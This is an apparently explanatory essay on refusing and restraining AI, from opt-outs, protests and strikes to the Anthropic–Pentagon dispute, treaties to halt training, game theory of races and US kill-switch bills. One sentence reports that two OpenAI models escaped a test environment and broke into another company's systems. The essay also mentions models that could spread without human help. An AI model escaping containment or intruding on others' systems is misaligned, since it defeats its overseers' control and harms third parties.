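There is little evidence about how often people refuse automated decisions, but a similar choice about health data in England gives some idea. Patients there can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for research and planning, and about one in twenty has done so. Refusing is easy and doesn't affect their own treatment, so fewer people might refuse an AI system if that meant waiting longer for a loan or a diagnosis. But some people who don't mind sharing their records may object to a program that makes decisions about them.

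Individual refusals can also add up. In June 2021, after publicity about a plan to collect records from family doctors, more than a million people in England opted out. The government postponed the plan. Doctors and campaigners had also objected, so we can't credit the opt-outs alone, but a database missing a million more people is less useful to researchers. A person who opts out of a hiring program has less effect on it, because the program works just as well on everyone else.

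People who use their rights after a decision may get less than they hoped for. Several Uber drivers sued the company after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that some of these decisions were automated and that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers how it had made the decisions. This was a success, since people can't contest a decision they don't understand. But it took years, and the drivers needed a union and lawyers.

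Opting out is hardest when the state uses the system. James and colleagues point out that people can hardly function without some government and corporate services, and that governments which move services online often close the offices people used before. Someone who refuses the online form may then have no other way to get the service.

### Refusal as a political demand

James and colleagues are among the scholars who think individual rights are the wrong focus. They distinguish refusing a technology from the more common demands to give everyone access to it and to make it transparent. New York, for instance, replaced its payphones with kiosks offering free wireless internet, partly to help poorer neighbourhoods get online. Critics said the real aim was to collect and sell data about the users. Better access would bring more people into that arrangement and transparency would let them read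 about it, but neither would let a neighbourhood ask whether it wanted internet access on those terms.

Toronto campaigners against the "smart" district said they wanted to "put No on the table". James and colleagues say that refusal should open up other possibilities, such as different public services, as well as end a project. This aim is appealing, but it makes success hard to judge, because a campaign can block a kiosk without getting anyone a better internet connection.

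Staff at Google DeepMind, an AI company, have argued that refusal alone is too narrow a response. In *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, Agnew, McKee and colleagues observe that few people can opt out of AI and that many would rather change it than lose its benefits. They want people to have ways of resisting AI that don't need its operator's consent, require no special skills or money, act quickly enough to prevent harm, and don't expose anyone to too much risk.

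Most existing ways to refuse AI have limits. *AI resistance* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes "data poisoning", in which artists make tiny changes to their pictures so that AI models trained on them learn the wrong things. Artists can do this without a company's permission, but they need suitable software, and it doesn't help someone whose loan application a program has just rejected. An official complaint requires less skill, but it depends on the cooperation of the organisation that caused the harm.

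### The exam grades that England withdrew

HIIG also lists the outcry over A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator then used a formula that gave each school a set of grades based largely on its past results, and assigned those grades to students by rank. A brilliant student at a school that had rarely earned top grades might therefore be unable to get one. The formula relied more on teachers' predictions in very small classes, which are more common at private schools.

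The grading formula lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers in England had predicted. Students learned their results on 13 August and protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August the government abandoned the formula and gave each student the teacher's grade, or the formula's grade if that was higher.

The formula was a fairly simple statistical method, not AI in the modern sense, but the case shows unusually clearly what made refusal possible. The harm reached thousands of people on the same morning, so they could easily compare results and see a pattern. They also had public sympathy and an obvious person to blame. Most importantly, the teachers' grades already existed and could replace the formula's. If the government had asked teachers only to rank their students, even loud protests could not have made it drop the formula in four days.

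Refusing the formula also caused problems. Teachers' grades were inflated, as the regulator had said, so the share of top grades rose from about 28 to 38 per cent, and some universities had more students with a claim to a place than they had room for. The protesters were still right that the formula was unfair to individuals.

By Agnew and colleagues' standards, the protest was quick, fairly safe and open to anyone, but it succeeded only because ministers gave way. That seems less of a weakness than their framework suggests. People who can force a government to change its mind have some control over what it does, even if they can't act without it.

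Sharma notes that police in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago shelved some crime-prediction programs after criticism from researchers and residents, and that Oakland and Santa Cruz banned the practice. A ban is harder to reverse because the city council would have to vote to lift it, while a police chief can bring back a shelved program without a vote.

### Workers who withhold their labour

Workers can sometimes refuse more effectively than the people a system affects, because employers need their labor. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios can't require writers to use AI, and they can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's source material. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The writers were able to win these limits because studios could not yet make good scripts without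 them. A union whose members were easy to replace would have had much less bargaining power.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the American military use AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. The employees changed what Google did for several years, which is what they had asked for, but the military continued the project with other suppliers.

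### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse openly, as company policy. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also said that AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. When Anthropic held to its limits on both uses, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps its products out of defence work. The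 government had previously used this kind of measure mainly against foreign firms. OpenAI, a rival, almost immediately announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk under two laws and challenged both designations, with opposite results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic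 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

### Safeguard or private veto?

People who welcome Anthropic's refusal can point out that the maker of a system often knows its weaknesses best. If its engineers think a model will attack the wrong people, they should be able to say so and decline to supply it for that purpose. Legal limits may also come too late. No American law had specifically addressed what AI could do with records the government buys, so a promise to act lawfully left many questions about that use unanswered.

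The objection to Anthropic setting limits is that nobody elected it. A democratic government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Another supplier might refuse to let its software be used to defend an ally, or object to a policy that most citizens support. Someone who approves of Anthropic's two limits might not want its rivals to have the power to set their own.

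The government's worry about security is also reasonable. An army that depends on a model is much like the hospital that depends on its triage supplier. If the maker can change or restrict the model later, the army may find in the middle of an operation that the model no longer does what it used to. This is an argument against letting suppliers interfere after delivery, but a weaker one against a supplier who states its limits before anyone signs, because the buyer can then go elsewhere.

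The Pentagon was also free to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, and nobody would have had much reason to complain. But it designated Anthropic a risk, which affected what its contractors could use and warned other suppliers what might happen if they refused. Roughly speaking, the two courts disagreed about whether this was a sensible precaution or a punishment, although they were applying different laws.

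Anthropic's refusal kept it from agreeing to uses it opposed and made a dispute over contract terms public, but the Pentagon could still seek the same abilities from another company. If no other company could supply an equally good model, the refusal might stop a weapon, but a private firm would then be deciding national policy. The democratic objection to a supplier's refusal therefore grows stronger as the refusal becomes more effective. Congress could avoid this problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

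## Can governments keep the ability to halt or limit advanced AI?

A law limiting what the Pentagon does with AI would have no effect on a laboratory in another country. This matters most for dangers that cross borders. If a company in one country built an AI system that nobody could control, countries that had banned such systems would be in as much danger as the country that had allowed it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, but someone who doesn't share that view and thinks a halt would be foolish today might still want governments to be able to impose one in five years. By Barnett's definition, the option remains open as long as major governments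 would "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk.

### Why training is easier to restrain than use

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous calculation on specialised chips to set its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett assumes that governments would restrain training and mostly leave inference alone. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that lets people train equally capable models with less computation. Each government would let others check that it was complying.

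If governments halted AI development, people could still use existing models, so a hospital that depends on a triage program could keep it. A halt would therefore be much less painful than giving up AI.

Barnett focuses on training because it is hard to hide. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of just a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights are also easy to copy. For the largest openly available models, they take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to its rivals. Governments would then have to monitor what people did with quite small groups of chips, which would be far more intrusive than watching a few giant data centres.

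Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe by itself, give substantial help in building a system that could, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition. That is becoming harder to assume, since AI companies already use their models for much of the work of building the next ones.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

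Barnett lists four groups of developments, 15 in total, that could make restraint impossible or much harder, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People find ways to defeat chip monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chips come from too many places to track | |
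| Limits on training | | Developers can train a model across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Training becomes more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less computation, or models gain abilities by running for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can run and spread without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI or strongly supports its development; power shifts between states, or they go to war | |

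Most of the political problems are reversible, or at least not hopeless, because governments can change their minds. The problems that are almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, since people can't unlearn a better training method or recall a file that thousands have downloaded. This is a harsher version of Collingridge's dilemma. The hospital could recover from its dependence by training nurses for a few years, but there is no similar remedy for a published model.

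The problems also make one another worse. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years at the slowest rate, or about three in two years at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which would be much harder if chips had already spread around the world.

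Barnett's ratings are his own judgement, and some are debatable. He rates the spread of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The list also depends on the kind of restraint he has in mind. A government that only wanted to make companies pay for the damage their models cause would not need to know where every chip was. But any government that wants to be confident about what companies are training, whether to stop them, slow them or make them use certain safety methods, needs many of the same tools.

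### The treaty that would apply the brakes

Barnett took his assumed regime from a draft treaty he helped write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The ban would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

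The treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Nor could anyone keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

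The coalition would also restrict research aimed at more capable general AI, while allowing narrower work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computation would soon be useless without such restrictions. Inspectors would interview researchers, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Countries that broke the rules or did not join could face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Barnett mentions military force for extreme cases, so the treaty itself could cause a conflict.

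Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies the treaty. They also admit that governments don't have the political will for it, so they describe stages that would begin with sharing information.

### Building brakes and using them

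The early stages could appeal to people who oppose the treaty. Barnett recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated among a few suppliers, and pay for research on monitoring. Governments would also require AI companies to report what their models can do and what has gone wrong, and the United States and China would start exchanging similar information. None of these steps would stop anyone from training a model. They are justified by their option value, as is the hospital's decision to keep enough nurses to work without its program.

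The hospital can use its program for years, discover a problem and then go back to nurses. But if Barnett is right about deletion, governments can't let a company train a dangerous model, see what it does and then go back to a world without it. Keeping the ability to halt AI may therefore require governments to halt training before they have clear evidence that they should.

Barnett adds that nobody knows where that point is, because researchers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. He concludes that governments should act early. The uncertainty is a good reason to start on measures that take years and cost fairly little, such as tracking chips. It helps less in deciding when to stop training, because someone could have made the same argument for stopping several years ago. A government would still have to weigh the chance that the next model is the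 dangerous one against what the country would lose by forbidding it.

### When would two rivals both hold back?

Even governments that could halt or limit advanced AI might be afraid to do so first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

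The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the race to superintelligence may be less hopeless than that. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10 per cent. The rival may believe that its own engineers are the careful ones, and so that the risk is 50 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if you do. Each country acts on its own estimates, though at least one must be wrong.

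The best choice also depends on how much a country cares about who leads the world afterwards. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70, and extinction at 0. If both rush, suppose that each is equally likely to get there first. The expected values for your country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 63 | 16 |
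| **Your country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

For example, the 63 is a 0.9 chance of survival multiplied by 70, and the 33 is halfway between 50 (if your country builds first) and 16 (if its rival does).

If the rival holds back, your country should too, because 63 is more than 50. If the rival rushes, your country should rush, because 33 is more than 16. The rival reasons the same way, so the two stable outcomes are that both hold back or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

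In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on trust. With these numbers, your country should hold back if it is more than about 57 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspections are useful if they give each side that much confidence, even if they could miss some violations. Expecting betrayal can also cause it, which is why Carlsmith warns against assuming that an agreement with China is impossible.

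But mutual restraint is not always stable. If a country values a shared world at only 50, holding back alongside its rival is worth 45, and it does better by rushing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries will race unless something penalizes breaking an agreement. With Carlsmith's risks, mutual restraint is stable only if countries value the shared world above about 56.

The situation is worse still if a country's leaders don't believe in the danger. If they think the risk of extinction is 5 per cent whatever anyone does, rushing while the rival waits is worth 95 to them. Mutual restraint and a race are both worth 66.5, so they have no reason even to sign an agreement.

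The danger could also be so great that nobody should race. If two hurried projects could each destroy humanity independently, the chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Racing would then be worth 14 to your country and holding back 16, even if its rival raced.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what leaders believe about the risk. Scher and colleagues expect governments to cooperate once they understand the risk. They may be right if the evidence becomes clear, but experts still disagree widely about how large it is, and a government that wants to win has a motive to believe the lower estimates.

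### Who would hold the switch?

Carlsmith supports building the ability to halt or limit AI, but his main concern is that restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. The American aviation authority, for instance, certifies aircraft but doesn't build any. Rival states would have difficulty finding anyone neutral enough to do this. Inspectors could not judge whether a new American model was safe without learning how it worked, and the United States would assume that some of them were passing its secrets to China.

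Governments could avoid this problem by merging their AI projects into one, or by letting one dominant country enforce the rules, but either would give a few people control over the most powerful technology in the world. Governments could also forbid all further progress, so that inspectors would never have to approve a new model, but then there would be no way to resume development when it became safe.

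Scher and colleagues reply that power will become even more concentrated without a treaty, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This assumes that somebody could control it, which they doubt. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about control than Scher and colleagues are, but those people are also the most likely to raise the objection.

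The ability to halt AI gives power to whoever holds it. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they securely report their location, and wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A government that could cut off anyone's AI would resemble Pettit's doorkeeper, who dominates people even if he never shuts the door. The usual remedy is to limit such power through courts, published rules and expiry dates. Governments would be wise to settle these limits before building the system, since people who already hold the power may not want to give it up.

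### Losing a lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. A country that holds back alone therefore gains little safety and may lose the lead to a government that is less careful or less free.

This objection is strong against stopping alone and weaker against an agreement that binds everyone, but Carlsmith thinks supporters of restraint have been too slow to admit that it still applies in the second case. A pause gives those behind time to catch up, and an agreement to share safety information could help them do so. If the leading countries are democracies, they might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Whether a pause is worth that risk depends on how likely permanent dictatorship and extinction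 are, and on how bad one thinks each would be.

### What delay costs

Restraint would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Nick Bostrom has argued that if superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, those alive today would benefit from a delay of a few years at most. About 60 million people, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year. Carlsmith combines this figure with a rough guess that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, carry a 0.1 per cent risk each year of ending civilisation. On the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would remove all these risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

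Suppose that four years of safety research would reduce the risk of extinction from 50 to 12 per cent, and another six years would reduce it only to 10. The first four years would cut the risk by more than nine percentage points a year, which easily justifies the delay. The next six would cut it by a third of a point a year. That is less than the 0.75 per cent of people who would die each year while waiting, so people alive today would do better to go ahead after the first four years. But it is more than the 0.1 per cent risk to civilisation, so someone who cares mainly about future generations would keep waiting.

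This makes it hard to justify a rule that development may resume only when everyone agrees that it is safe. It also shows that a pause does little good if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Carlsmith therefore wants safety research, including research done by AI, to continue during a pause. The treaty restricts some research that might improve safety, because a discovery can make a model both easier to control and more capable.

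### Could anyone verify it for long enough?

Computation is much easier to monitor than research, because leading AI chips come from very few factories and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this decline, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up.

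Searching the whole world for secret research might also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that anyone could keep this up for decades.

Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. This is encouraging about whether rival states would agree to inspections, but less so about whether inspectors could detect violations, since they can count missiles but a research idea may exist only in a few people's heads. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals check that they were off. But people could no longer use existing models, and a society that depended on them would be in the same position as the hospital.

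Supporters of restraint therefore disagree about how long it needs to last. Imperfect verification may be enough if people can learn to control advanced AI within a few years. But Scher and colleagues think this might take decades, in which case the treaty would have to keep working long after Carlsmith expects it to fail.

### Adapting instead of stopping

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much more emphasis on helping society cope. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform.

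A major practical advantage of resilience is that no rival has to agree to it. A country that secures its water supply against hackers is safer whether the attacker uses a new model or an old one, and whether or not anyone is hiding chips. Resilience also avoids giving anyone the power to shut AI down. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace of change, there may be enough time to adapt as problems appear.

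Scher and colleagues had already replied to the general argument for adapting. They think some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will always be easier than defence, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a head start. An AI system that escaped human control would be even harder to adapt to. This reply is convincing if such a system is a serious possibility in the near future, but the two sides disagree largely about whether it is. In the meantime, governments can prepare to adapt while also keeping the ability to limit AI. Better disease monitoring doesn't interfere with keeping track of AI chips, although the two may compete for money and attention.

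### The companies ask for brakes

In June 2026, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good. Its own words were that it would be good for the world "to have the option", though the headline of Pigman (2026), *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, makes this sound like a demand to stop.

On 28 July, staff at several companies made a similar request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had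 escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which signers made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the signers were senior. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, complained that the wording played down the danger. A stronger statement would probably have had fewer signatures, and people who disagree about the danger can support the modest request in this one.

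In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause development unilaterally if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

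Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons for dropping its promise to stop. It said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to provide. Critics can fairly reply that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic, which judged the promise no longer sensible, also benefits from dropping it.

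The new policy still includes two conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Anthropic is acting like a player in a stag hunt, who holds back only if the others do. But it judges the evidence itself, and it is possible that neither condition will ever hold in a close race. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it no longer promises to pause when its rivals carry on.

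### The bills in Congress

The American government has shown that it can stop companies from offering a model. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. The government did this with few published rules. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give such powers a clearer legal basis, but none had passed by 4 December 2026.

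*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
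- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports, centred on transparency, independent audits and incident reports.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closest to a literal off switch. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced in July in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

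Such a switch would be valuable if a model misbehaved on its developer's own computers, but it would not reach a stolen or published copy or stop another company from training a similar model. Requiring approval before release has a similar weakness, because a company may already be using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act's limit on how fast capabilities grow is the closest of these powers to what Barnett wants, because it could apply before a dangerous model exists.

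All four proposals are also purely American. If they passed, they could give the government better information about US companies, which it would need before it could offer China any assurance about them. But President Trump's "joint guardrails" with China still lack details, and letting each other's inspectors into data centres would be a much larger step.
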